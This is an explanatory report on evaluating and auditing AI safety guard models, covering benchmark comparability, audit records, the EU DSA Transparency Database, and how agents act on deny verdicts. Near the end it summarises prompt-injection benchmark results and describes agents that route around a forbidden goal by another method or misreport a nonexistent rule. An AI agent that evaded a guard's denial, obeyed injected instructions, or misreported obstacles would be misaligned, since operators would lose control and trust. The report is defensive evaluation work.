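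*Benchmarks & Model Cards* gives Mozilla.ai's rules for these tables. Two scores count as comparable only if they share the dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software. A missing score appears as a dash, never as 0. These are good rules. For example, they stop anyone from ranking a score at the best possible threshold against one at a fixed 0.5.

The threshold policy for every score in the table is "native-valid", which means the test uses each converter's own rule for setting `valid`. That suits a developer who plans to keep the default settings. But the software treats Llama Guard's and Qwen3Guard's scores as comparable because their threshold policies have the same name, even though only Qwen3Guard's rule has to handle a middle label. The software would also treat scores from different revisions of a dataset as comparable, because the revision is "unspecified"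 for every score. Such a mismatch is unlikely here, though, because one version of the testing software produced all the scores.

### Model sizes and samples

The name "Llama Guard" covers more than one model, including versions of Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table's figures are probably for the 1B version, because Mozilla.ai lists the default model under a licence that only that version has. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same data and reported an F1 of 25.2% for the 1B version and 69.9% for the 8B version. Qwen3Guard's default is its smallest model, at 0.6B, while WildGuard has 7B parameters. The table therefore compares models of very different sizes as well as different vendors.

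Scores also depend on which test items are used. Mozilla.ai's score of 0.798 for Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's set uses the strict reading, under which the Qwen team reports only 0.688 for its much larger 8B model. The small model is unlikely to be that much better, so Mozilla.ai probably used a different sample. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), a collection of 40 test sets, lists OpenAI's set as 1,680 items, 31% of them unsafe. A guard with 90% recall and a 32% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 0.69 on that mix, but 0.81 on a sample with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. A balanced sample could therefore explain the whole difference.

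The OR-Bench rates correspond to 36, 225 and 232 out of 285, which suggests the test used 285 prompts. A sample of that size has a margin of error of up to about 5 percentage points, so the gap between WildGuard and Qwen3Guard could be chance, but Llama Guard's lead over both is too large to be chance.

WildGuard's two rates are harder to reconcile. It flagged 3 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and, by the same calculation, 225 of the 285 from OR-Bench. A buyer comparing false-alarm rates would choose WildGuard or rule it out depending on which of the two benchmarks they saw. If OR-Bench's prompts are closer to the border between safe and unsafe, WildGuard may be applying a stricter policy to them rather than making 225 mistakes. The buyer would have to read some of the flagged prompts to find out.

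### Reducing every output to "safe" or "unsafe"

Evaluators usually handle differences in meaning by reducing every output to two classes. Bassani and Sanchez did so because they couldn't map every dataset's categories to one taxonomy, and because some datasets contain only unsafe items and don't categorize them. *AprielGuard* (2025) gives the similar reason that incompatible definitions make comparisons by category unreliable.

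Results from Mo and colleagues support this worry. They relabelled items from nine datasets under one taxonomy of 15 categories. Llama Guard 3 8B scored an F1 of 69.9% for telling safe from unsafe but only 13.8% for naming the right categories. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 80.2% and 37.5%. Part of the drop comes from testing guards on a taxonomy they had never seen. Even with only two classes, though, someone still has to decide which outputs count as unsafe.

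In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guards on text. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on both text and images. One of those guards was their own, and it scores risk from 0 to 100.

| Evaluation | Test items | How an output becomes "safe" or "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 7,232 prompts from three datasets | Software parses each guard's native answer about the prompt |
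| Bassani and Sanchez | 40 datasets | Each guard has to supply one "unsafe probability" per item |
| Harsh and colleagues | 79,331 items from four datasets | Each guard has its own rule; "controversial" and "impolite" count as unsafe |
| Wang and colleagues | 11 tasks from existing benchmarks, plus 5,000 new items | Rival guards keep their native rule, Qwen3Guard gets both readings, and the new guard gets a threshold for each benchmark |

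GuardBench's software accepts only a number for each item, so a developer who tests WildGuard has to turn its "yes" or "no" into something like 1 or 0. This conversion doesn't affect F1 at a threshold of 0.5, but the resulting numbers don't measure how confident WildGuard was.

Artificial Analysis ran each guard as its developer recommends. Some guards, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, need a policy from the customer, so Artificial Analysis wrote and published one. The scores for these guards therefore depend on how closely that policy matches the test labels, as well as on the quality of the model. For example, the policy treats a request for a romance scene between consenting adults as safe. If the people who labelled a dataset considered such requests unsafe, gpt-oss-safeguard would lose points for following its instructions. Google's ShieldGemma received a guideline that covers more than the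 four categories Google advertises for it.

Wang and colleagues are unusually careful in reporting results for guards that can't be run on every test. Guards that accept only text have dashes instead of scores for the image tasks. They report a guard's average for a group of tasks only if it has a score for every task in the group, so missing scores on hard tasks can't raise the average.

### How the rules change the ranking

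Harsh and colleagues rank guard models by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard ranks first, with 84.0% recall, when its "controversial" label is counted as unsafe. When the same verdicts are scored with "controversial" counted as safe, its recall falls to 46.8% and it drops to tenth place, while its precision rises from 68.8% to 89.1%.

Ranking by recall also favors guards that flag many items, and Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the safe ones. A program that flagged everything would have 100% recall and rank first. Because 54.7% of the items are unsafe, its F1 score would be 0.71, higher than the scores of eight of the 14 guards.

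The test labels also depend on a threshold. About 85% of the items, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset with toxicity scores from an automated tool. Harsh and colleagues counted an item as unsafe if its highest toxicity score was above 0.5. Bassani and Sanchez had left this dataset out of GuardBench, partly because its labels come from a machine.

Qwen3Guard had the best recall at every threshold Harsh and colleagues tried, but its F1 rank fell from first at 0.4 to second at 0.5 and tenth at 0.7. They justify using 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their figures all five leading guards have a higher F1 at 0.4. Even a clear peak would be a poor reason to choose a threshold, because the threshold should reflect what people consider toxic rather than how well the guards score.

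An evaluator can also favour one guard by tuning only that guard. On the existing benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used thresholds between 20 and 65 for their own guard. They chose these on validation data, which is good practice, but the rival guards kept their native rules. On the four text tasks, the largest version of their guard averages 83.7%, while Qwen3Guard averages 82.5% under the loose reading and 81.1% under the strict one. If Qwen3Guard could use the better reading for each task, as in the Qwen team's own headline average, it would average 84.2% and rank first. That would be too generous to Qwen3Guard, but a lead of 1.2 points is too small to show which guard is better when only one could be tuned to each benchmark.

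### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, mapped the methods of six rating agencies onto one taxonomy to find out why their ratings diverge. They separated three sources of divergence, which Berg (2022), in *ESG Measurement and Impact*, sums up as three questions:

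- Scope: which attributes does the rating include?
- Measurement: how does the agency measure them?
- Weight: how does it combine them into one rating?

Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence among ESG ratings, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Those shares needn't hold for guard models, but the method carries over well. In the following invented example, two vendors report overall recall from their own tests.

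| Harm | Guard A's recall | Share of A's test | Guard B's recall | Share of B's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 90% | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Self-harm | 80% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Defamation | 40% | 20% | Not covered | 0% |
| Overall | 76% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

Guard B's advertised recall is 10 points higher than Guard A's, but B's vendor didn't test defamation. Without defamation, A's recall rises to 85%, so scope explains 9 of the 10 points. B's test also consists mostly of violence, which B detects better than self-harm. With equal numbers of both harms, B's recall falls to 80%, a change of 6 points due to weight. The remaining difference is due to measurement, and A leads by 5 points because it recognises self-harm more often. A is therefore the better choice for the teenagers' app, despite its lower advertised score.

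The results by category from Harsh and colleagues contain real examples of the same effects. The table shows recall for four of their guards.

| Guard | Overall | Violence | Suicide and self-harm | Harassment | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 77.8% | 76.3% |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 57.2% | 43.1% |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 18.6% | 41.6% | 89.5% | 92.3% |
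| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 80.7% | 81.5% | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard has low recall on harassment and profanity largely because its taxonomy has no category for either. Rare categories also barely affect the overall figures. Only 173 of the 43,393 unsafe items concern suicide or self-harm. Llama Guard 4 catches about twice as many of these as EthicalEye does, but EthicalEye still ranks four places higher.

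Weighting also affects rankings on GuardBench's public leaderboard, which averages F1 over six columns. Two are for English prompts and responses, and the other four are for prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. In October 2025, MD-Judge was eleventh of 15 guards on the leaderboard, but it would have been fifth on the two English columns alone. IBM Research points out in *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that its Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places. They also hold six of the top ten when only the English columns are counted. But the leaderboard didn't include Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard 4, so it couldn't show whether IBM's guards were better than those.

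Two other entries on the leaderboard are versions of the original Llama Guard that NVIDIA retrained, one "defensive" and one "permissive". They average 82.2% and 80.3%, a gap about twice the one between first and second place.

Mo and colleagues provide some evidence about how much of the difference between vendors comes from their definitions. They trained eight guard models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on the same labels. Before training, the models' F1 scores on the study's data ranged from 25.2% to 80.2%. Afterwards, they ranged from 89.8% to 91.4%. The original gaps are therefore a poor measure of how well each model can learn a given policy.

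Training on shared labels made the guards nearly equal only on data like the training data. The gaps returned on two datasets that Mo and colleagues had left out of the training. Of the four retrained guards they tested there, Llama Guard 3 8B had the best F1, at 66.1%, and Qwen3Guard 8B had the worst, at 36.9%.

Separating the three sources relies on category results, which can also be misleading. Berg and colleagues found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores in specific categories. Guards could have the same problem. Llama Guard writes "unsafe" before any category code, so its overall judgment of a message could lead it to add codes that don't apply.

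### What a fair comparison has to publish

Readers can check a ranking, or recalculate it for their own needs, if the evaluator publishes five things:

- The policy that each guard applied and the policy behind the test labels. Otherwise readers can't tell a mistake from a difference in rules.
- The mode, including the model's size and version and settings such as Qwen3Guard's strict reading.
- The threshold for each guard and the data that the evaluator used to choose it.
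- The reduction rule that turned each native output into "safe" or "unsafe", including the treatment of middle labels and unreadable replies.
- The results by category, with the number of items in each. An overall score can conceal the large differences between categories that *GuardSet-X* found.

The evaluations above each publish much of this information. Artificial Analysis publishes every prompt and policy it used, Harsh and colleagues report recall by category, and Wang and colleagues list their thresholds. The number of test items is easy to overlook. HiveTrace, which runs another guard leaderboard, warns that it doesn't publish sample sizes or confidence intervals, so small differences in rank may mean nothing.

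An official benchmark with one policy and one threshold would be simpler for buyers, but it would force the nurses' service and the teenagers' app to judge vendors by the same rules. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) reject the equivalent for ESG ratings because it "would set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could manipulate and nobody would have a reason to improve. Their argument is at least as strong for guard models, since a vendor can train on a public test.

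### Ranking vendors on one company's own data

A company with one fixed policy can rank vendors without these public comparisons by labeling a sample of its own messages according to that policy and running every guard on them. The labels then fit the policy, the mix of harms matches the product, and the reduction rule is the one the company will use. The guards' taxonomies can differ, because the company only needs to know which guard makes the fewest serious mistakes on its messages.

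A common interface like the one in *Introducing any-guardrail* makes such a test much easier to run. Mozilla.ai has worked this way. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes 120 pairs of scenarios, in five languages, about refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers scored them on six rights-based criteria. In one scenario from *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an Iranian asylum seeker asks whether relatives can send cryptocurrency to pay for education, and which sanctions exemptions apply. A general benchmark is unlikely to test whether a guard handles that question well.

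Suppose the teenagers' app labels 1,000 messages, of which 70 break its policy. One guard performs like the invented guard in the first section, so it misses 14 violations and wrongly flags 93 acceptable messages. A rival misses 20 and wrongly flags 60. The rival ranks higher by F1, 0.56 against 0.51. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false block, the first guard is the better choice for the app, because its weighted error total is 14 × 9 + 93 = 219 and the rival's is 20 × 9 + 60 = 240.

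However, the sample may be too small to settle the question. Suppose the first guard catches 10 violations that the second misses, and the second catches 4 that the first misses. If both were equally good at catching violations, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. The operator should label more messages before signing a long contract.

Disagreement between guards can help the operator find messages that need careful labeling. Wang and colleagues compared the combined verdicts of three guards with existing human labels. The human label was "unsafe" for 2.7% of the requests that all three guards called safe, 96.5% of those that all three called unsafe, and 55.8% of those on which the guards were most evenly split. The sample sent for labeling still needs randomly chosen messages on which the guards agree, because otherwise the operator would never discover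 the violations that every guard misses.

The operator should also choose a threshold for each guard on one part of the sample and compare the guards on the rest, so that every guard has the same chance to be adjusted. The ranking will hold only for this policy and these model versions. The nurses' service could run the same guards through the same software and correctly rank them in the opposite order. The operator has to repeat the test if a vendor releases a new model or the app changes its rules, and a rule change also requires relabeling some of the messages first.

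## Auditing decisions from stored verdicts

An audit examines decisions that a guard and its host have already made, often months later and using only the stored record. Suppose a user of the teenagers' app complains in June about a reply that the app blocked in March, and the log contains only "blocked, category S11". The auditor has to answer five questions, and each requires different fields.

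| Audit question | Fields the record needs | What "blocked, category S11" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rule applied correctly? | The text, the rule's number, the policy version and the words that broke the rule | Which rule applied, and to which words |
| Were similar cases treated alike? | The same fields for allowed messages, plus the context the guard received | Whether the app allowed the same text elsewhere |
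| Would another threshold have changed the outcome? | The original score and the threshold in force | Whether it was a close call |
| Who or what decided? | The guard's name and version, and any human review or override | Whether a guard, a moderator or a fail-closed rule blocked the reply |
| Can the decision be reproduced? | The exact input after templating, the model version, its settings and the policy text | Everything needed to run the check again |

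The auditor can count this block and see the general type of harm, but can't answer any of the five questions. The code doesn't show which guard made the decision, because PolyGuard uses the same codes as Llama Guard.

Some of these questions require records of allowed messages as well as blocked ones. If the app blocked a question from one user and allowed the same question from another, the auditor can find the inconsistency only if the log includes both. Similarly, the scores of blocked messages show which ones a higher threshold would have released, but the operator needs the scores of allowed messages to find out what a lower threshold would have caught. A host that logs only what AARTS requires won't have those scores, because the requirement doesn't cover allowed actions.

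GuardrailOutput can store several of the fields in the table, but the host itself has to store the threshold and the policy. Even with a complete record, rerunning the guard may not reproduce the verdict exactly, because a guard that writes out its reasoning can reach a different answer each time, as Na found for about 5% of inputs.

### The Digital Services Act database

The European Union has had a shared format for moderation decisions since September 2023. Article 17 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict the users' content. The statement must include the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. Under Article 24(5), online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, the DSA Transparency Database.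 *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026.

The database records platforms' decisions, not the outputs of guard models. A decision may have started with a classifier, a user's complaint or a moderator's own search, and a person may have overruled the software. The database therefore can't show how accurate any guard model is, but it shows what happens when many organisations have to describe their judgments in the same fields.

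The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists those fields. The required fields include a category from a fixed list, the type of content, the facts on which the decision was based, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Additional categories, more specific keywords and the content's language are optional. The table applies the five audit questions to the format.

| Audit question | Relevant fields | What is missing |
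|---|---|---|
| Was the rule applied correctly? | The ground, the facts, and an explanation of why the content broke the rule | The content |
| Were similar cases treated alike? | Category, keywords, type of content and countries affected | Similar content that the platform left alone |
| Would another threshold have changed the outcome? | None | The score and the threshold |
| Who or what decided? | The platform's name and the two automation fields | The model, or the person's role |
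| Can the decision be reproduced? | None | The content, the model and its settings |

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* introduced uniform templates for the periodic reports in which platforms summarise their moderation, and the Commission changed the database's format to match on 1 July 2025. The category "Scope of platform service" became "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The category "Pornography or sexualized content" disappeared, and the optional keyword "Adult sexual material" now belongs to the renamed category. An auditor who charts categories over time would see pornography decisions fall to zero in July 2025, even if platforms kept removing the same material.

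### Catch-all categories and uninformative entries

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. For five of the eight, the most common category was "Scope of platform service", which covered matters as different as nudity, age limits, language requirements and banned goods. Platforms could have reduced the ambiguity by adding more categories, but only Pinterest and X did so, in fewer than 0.04% of their statements. None of the eight recorded the language of the content.

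The catch-all may be popular partly because it always applies. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that any breach of a specific rule in a platform's terms is also a breach of those terms, so the platform has two correct categories and no rule for choosing between them. The keywords overlap too. "Age-specific restrictions" belongs to the catch-all, while "Age-specific restrictions concerning minors" belongs to the protection of minors. Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model match the rules of 31 services to the database's categories. The catch-all made up 21.4% of the matches, often alongside a specific category. That figure is weak evidence, because a human annotator rejected most of a sample of the model's matches, but the overlap in the published keywords doesn't depend on the model.

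Trujillo and colleagues recommend making the keywords compulsory. This would probably help, but a compulsory keyword can still be uninformative. About 83% of YouTube's statements already had a keyword, and it was always "other".

Required free-text fields have the same weakness. Brandes examined 25 recent statements from 25 platforms, and one had only the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In 18 of the 25, or 24 under a stricter reading, none of the free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for that. A language model did the grading and Brandes checked it, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern. Software that checks only whether a field is filled would accept all of these entries.

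### Mismatches with the platforms' own reports

Platforms also publish periodic reports, which researchers can compare with the database. In the first 100 days, X submitted about 466,000 statements to the database and marked none of them as involving automation. Its own report, for a partly overlapping period of 54 days, listed more than 2 million actions and classified 74.3% of its actions on accounts as automated. TikTok's report classified 45% of its removals as automatic, compared with 95% in the database.

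Some of these gaps could come from different readings of the same field. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements "fully automated". Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen "partially" because people regularly check the accuracy of its systems. Snapchat, which had an internal programme called "trusted flaggers", reported hundreds of notices from trusted flaggers before the EU had given anyone that official status under the DSA.

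The new templates were supposed to make the two accounts easier to reconcile. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested this on 630.27 million statements that the same eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The table shows how many actions six of the platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and its two columns should match.

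| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

For actions that followed a notice of illegal content, Snapchat's count is instead higher in the database, at about 1.76 million, than in its report, at 2,961. Different labels for ordinary user complaints might explain this, but the data can't confirm it or show which count is closer to the truth. Comparing the two sources also wouldn't reveal an action that a platform left out of both.

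Using the same template clearly didn't ensure that entries meant the same thing. Guard vendors would probably also interpret a field called "automated" or "severity" differently if they all had to fill it in without detailed instructions and regular checks.

### What the common format made possible

Before the database existed, outsiders mostly saw totals covering six months or more. Because the database stores individual decisions in one format, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, could compare 439 million statements from eight platforms. They found that 99% of decisions applied across the whole European Economic Area, and that only TikTok, YouTube and X reported restrictions specific to certain countries. Manual decisions were often slower and more local than automated ones, which tended to apply everywhere. These findings rely on self-reported fields, including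 X's doubtful automation data, but nobody could have made the comparison from eight differently organised reports.

Researchers found the mismatches because of the shared formats. For the 2023 study, Trujillo and colleagues had to extract figures from the platforms' reports by hand. Once the reports had a common machine-readable template, a program could do much of the comparison, although the researchers still had to correct wrong language codes and other formatting errors.

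Simple fields are therefore useful for questions about large numbers of decisions, such as how often platforms claim to use automation, but much less useful to a user who wants to know whether one removal was justified.

### Tamper-evident receipts for AI agents

An agent's actions can include payments and deletions, so an auditor must also consider that someone might alter the log later. AARM requires a receipt for every action it evaluates, including those it allows. Errico specifies that each receipt must contain at least the original action, the decision, the time and the policy context. It must also be cryptographically linked to the agent's identity, and anyone checking it must be able to detect unauthorised changes.

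This is a much better basis for an audit than "blocked, category S11". An auditor can compare what the agent tried to do with the policy, and can use the allowed actions to look for inconsistent treatment. But the minimum contents identify only the agent that acted, not the guard that judged the action or the person who approved it, and they don't include a score or a threshold. An operator who wants this information has to add fields for it.

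A common way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data change. If rₙ is the nth receipt and H is the function that computes the fingerprint, the log stores

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an old receipt would alter every later fingerprint. An operator who controls the whole log could still rewrite a receipt and recompute the rest of the chain. To prevent this, somebody outside the organisation has to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint.

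An unaltered log can still be incomplete, because a hash chain covers only the entries that someone wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's own log isn't enough to verify that claim. The auditor also needs the mail gateway's log, which shows every email that left, and the log of the separate server that issues approvals. If a complete approval log contains no approval for one of the emails, the claim is false. If the relevant part of that log is lost, the auditor should report that the question is undecidable instead of assuming that the email was approved.

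The same method would work for the teenagers' app. An auditor would check a claim that the guard examined every reply by comparing the guard's verdicts with a different system's list of delivered replies.

### Hardware evidence and the TRACE specification

A receipt may be intact and still come from software that the operator secretly modified. The Linux Foundation's TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) specification, which is unrelated to Wu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, addresses this problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the security company OPAQUE developed the specification with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A TRACE record links the environment in which an agent ran to the software, the policies applied, the data classifications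 and the tools the agent used.

The hardware provides the evidence through a process called attestation. Broadly, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that the operator can't read. A verifier compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software, and a customer or regulator can then decide whether to trust the result. This gives an auditor good evidence of which guard ran and under which policy, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the operator's account.

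According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, expects wide use of TRACE to let people limit agents' actions and prove afterwards which ones took place. He considers agents' reasoning hard to predict and told reporters nothing about judging it. His ambition is reasonable for actions that pass through the attested software, but it doesn't extend to whether the guard judged those actions correctly.

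The AISIX fault described earlier shows how a valid proof can accompany a worthless verdict. An attested record could correctly prove that an unmodified Qwen3Guard ran under the approved settings and returned "Safe", even though the model had checked an empty conversation while a harmful reply went to the user.

Brandes constructed two records that show different kinds of failure. The first falsely reports a disputed labelling decision as unanimous. It passes all of Brandes's automated checks, and a signature would not help, because it would protect a false record as well as a true one. An auditor could discover the error only by comparing the record with another one, such as the labelling platform's log of votes. The second record accurately reports a wrong decision. The system flagged a change to a clinical trial's goals that was made before enrolment started, but the rule covers only changes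 made afterwards. This record also passes the automated checks, but a reader can find the mistake by applying the stated rule to the listed dates.

A reviewer can find mistakes like the second one in a guard's verdicts only by looking at the messages the guard judged. The reviewer could relabel a sample of messages under the policy in force at the time, without seeing the original verdicts, and then compare the two sets of labels. This review requires keeping the messages, and proofs about the software cannot replace it.

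### Keeping evidence without keeping every conversation

Keeping every input would make audits easier, but it would create an archive of teenagers' conversations about overdoses and self-harm. A leak could do more damage than many wrongly blocked replies, which is a strong reason for an operator to keep less. This risk also explains some of the gaps in the DSA database. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that platforms must remove personal data before submitting a statement and that the database doesn't contain the moderated content. The database also leaves out the options for contesting a decision, since only the affected user needs them.

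Operators can store a hash of the input instead of the text. If the user who complained still has the conversation, the auditor can check that it is the one the guard judged, as long as the hash covers exactly the same text. An operator can also delete a message without breaking the chain of receipts if the receipt contains only the message's hash and the message itself is stored elsewhere.

But nobody can judge a deleted message from its hash. Hashes don't help find similar messages either, because changing one comma produces an unrelated hash. A plain hash may not keep a short message private, because someone who obtained the log could hash a few thousand likely questions about painkillers and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key doesn't leak along with the log.

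Restricted access keeps the text but limits who can read it. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, potentially including the content behind a statement. Ranucci and colleagues note that this has not been reliable so far. A smaller operator could let an outside auditor read selected conversations on the operator's systems and take away only the results, but the auditor would need to choose the conversations.

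Time limits are another compromise. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), statements stay searchable for 180 days and available in daily files for 540 days, after which the files go into cold storage. The public dashboard shows totals for the latest five years. On this schedule, the files that Trujillo and colleagues used for their first study left the public download page by mid-2025. Other researchers can still see totals from that period, but they can't download the individual statements from that page to check the study.

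An operator can also keep full inputs for only a random sample. Suppose the teenagers' app blocks 200,000 messages in a year and keeps 1,000 of them. If reviewers find that 80 of the 1,000 were wrongly blocked, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a margin of about 1.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to decide whether the guard needs attention. But the sample rarely helps a user who complains about a particular blocked message, because that message has only a 1 in 200 chance of being in it.

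Missed violations are harder to sample because they are rare. If the app allows 10 million messages and 2,000 of them break the policy, a random 1,000 would contain 0.2 violations on average. The operator could keep a larger share of the messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. If the app keeps each message i with a known probability πᵢ, the estimated total number of missed violations is

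Σ 1 ÷ πᵢ,

added up over the violations that reviewers find in the sample. A violation from a group in which the app keeps 1 message in 10 therefore counts as 10. This method needs a score for every allowed message at the time of the decision, so an operator whose guard returns only "safe" can't use it.

Individual complaints need a different rule. The app could keep the full input for every blocked reply until the complaint deadline, and longer if the user complains. It could then delete the input and keep the rule number, score, threshold, model version and keyed hash. These take little space, and auditors could still use them years later to find which decisions a different threshold would have changed.

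## How AI agents act on allow and deny verdicts

An AI agent receives a verdict within seconds and uses it to choose its next action. Most agents work in a loop. The language model proposes an action, such as a command that deletes a file, and the host sends the proposal to a guard before running it. If the verdict is "allow", the host runs the action and gives the model the result. If it is "deny", the host does not run the action and gives the model a message about the denial. The model then proposes another action, and the loop continues until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

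### Four meanings of a denial

Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete old files from a shared folder. The agent proposes a command that permanently deletes every file that nobody has opened for three years, and the guard returns only "deny". That verdict could mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What it would be in this case | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden goal | The company has to keep these records for seven years | Leave the files alone and tell the employee why |
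| Forbidden method | Agents may move files to the recycle bin but not delete them permanently | Move the files to the recycle bin |
| Missing permission | The folder belongs to another team, whose manager has to approve deletions | Ask the manager and wait |
| Failed check | The guard timed out before it reached a judgment | Submit the same command again, and report the fault if it persists |

An agent that mistakes a forbidden goal for a forbidden method will look for another way to remove records that the company has to keep. If it instead mistakes a timeout for a forbidden goal, it will leave the work undone and tell the employee about a rule that doesn't exist. Losing the records is worse, so an agent that receives a bare "deny" should stop and ask, although this wastes a lot of time if most denials come from timeouts or from methods that are easy to correct.

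All four meanings occur in tests. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), agents handled customer service for a simulated shop, airline and telecom company. A guard that checked each action against written rules stopped 1,702 tool calls. The policy prohibited 313 of these outright, and another 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. A further 551 were not valid calls, nearly all because telecom agents tried to use tools on the customer's own device. Faults in the software that supplies the guard with facts caused 72 more. Many of the other calls came too early, for example before the agent had looked up the customer's record.

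A denial doesn't imply that the proposed action is harmful. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate phones. The guard can label an action "safe" and still block it if there is good reason to step in before a violation occurs. Every block includes the boundary that applies and a concrete correction or request for clarification.

Other designs separate some of the meanings of a denial. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), which is for agents that operate a computer, distinguishes "unrelated" actions from "unsafe" ones. If the file-deleting agent started renaming photos, "unrelated" would be a signal to return to the task. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a way to mark denials that an approval could resolve. Without the mark, the host must assume that it can't request access. McGuinness also distinguishes missing authority from missing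 information. If the guard is missing only the date the files were last opened, the agent can supply it, but no information from the agent can replace the manager's approval.

*AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets users choose in advance what happens when an agent lacks a permission. The agent can suggest a way to avoid the restricted resource or ask the user how to proceed, or a language model can draft the missing permission for the user to approve. Users can also let the drafted permission take effect automatically, which is convenient but allows a model that an attacker might manipulate to override the denial.

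A format may also include a reason that the agent never receives. *Introducing AARTS* (Křoustek, 2026) describes the explanation in an AARTS verdict as intended for the user. If the host shows it only on the user's screen, the agent still has to guess the reason.

### Stopping an agent or explaining the denial

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue et al., 2026) compares two ways of using the same guard model. One ends the run as soon as the guard flags an action. The other gives the guard's analysis to the agent, which can then revise its plan.

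They tested this on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), which give agents ordinary tasks in areas such as banking, travel and law. Both also contain prompt injections, which are an attacker's instructions hidden in the text the agent processes. ASB's direct version puts the attack in the user's request, and its indirect version puts it in a tool's output. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

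| Agent's model | Test | No guard | Stop the run | Return feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 56.2% / 26.9% | 1.0% / 20.8% | 1.2% / 42.8% |
| GPT-4o | ASB, direct | 82.3% / 12.5% | 5.5% / 2.8% | 6.8% / 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | ASB, indirect | 80.0% / 48.0% | 5.5% / 46.6% | 6.2% / 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AgentDojo | 17.6% / 42.6% | 1.1% / 36.5% | 1.8% / 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASB, direct | 95.3% / 18.8% | 5.8% / 4.0% | 7.3% / 30.0% |
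| Qwen2.5-14B | ASB, indirect | 86.5% / 52.3% | 6.5% / 50.0% | 7.0% / 58.1% |

Stopping the run was slightly safer in all six comparisons, by at most 1.5 points. Returning feedback let the agent complete more ordinary tasks in all six, by between 2 and 26 points. Agents that received feedback also completed more of these tasks than agents with no guard, probably because the feedback steered them from the attacker's task back to the user's. The system that stops the run also has a separate filter for incoming text, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of stopping the run versus returning feedback.

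Mou and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit comes from the explanation. On the indirect version of ASB, they gave the Qwen agent only the guard's safety rating. Attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time, compared with 7.0% with full feedback and 86.5% with no guard. The agent completed 52.5% of ordinary tasks, about the same as with no guard, while full feedback raised this to 58.1%. The rating alone provided most of the protection but almost none of the improvement in task completion.

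On AgentDojo, the agents received feedback about once per task on average, and it increased the text they had to process by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen. However, they needed fewer steps, which Mou and colleagues attribute to agents no longer pursuing the attackers' goals.

### Replications and contrary results

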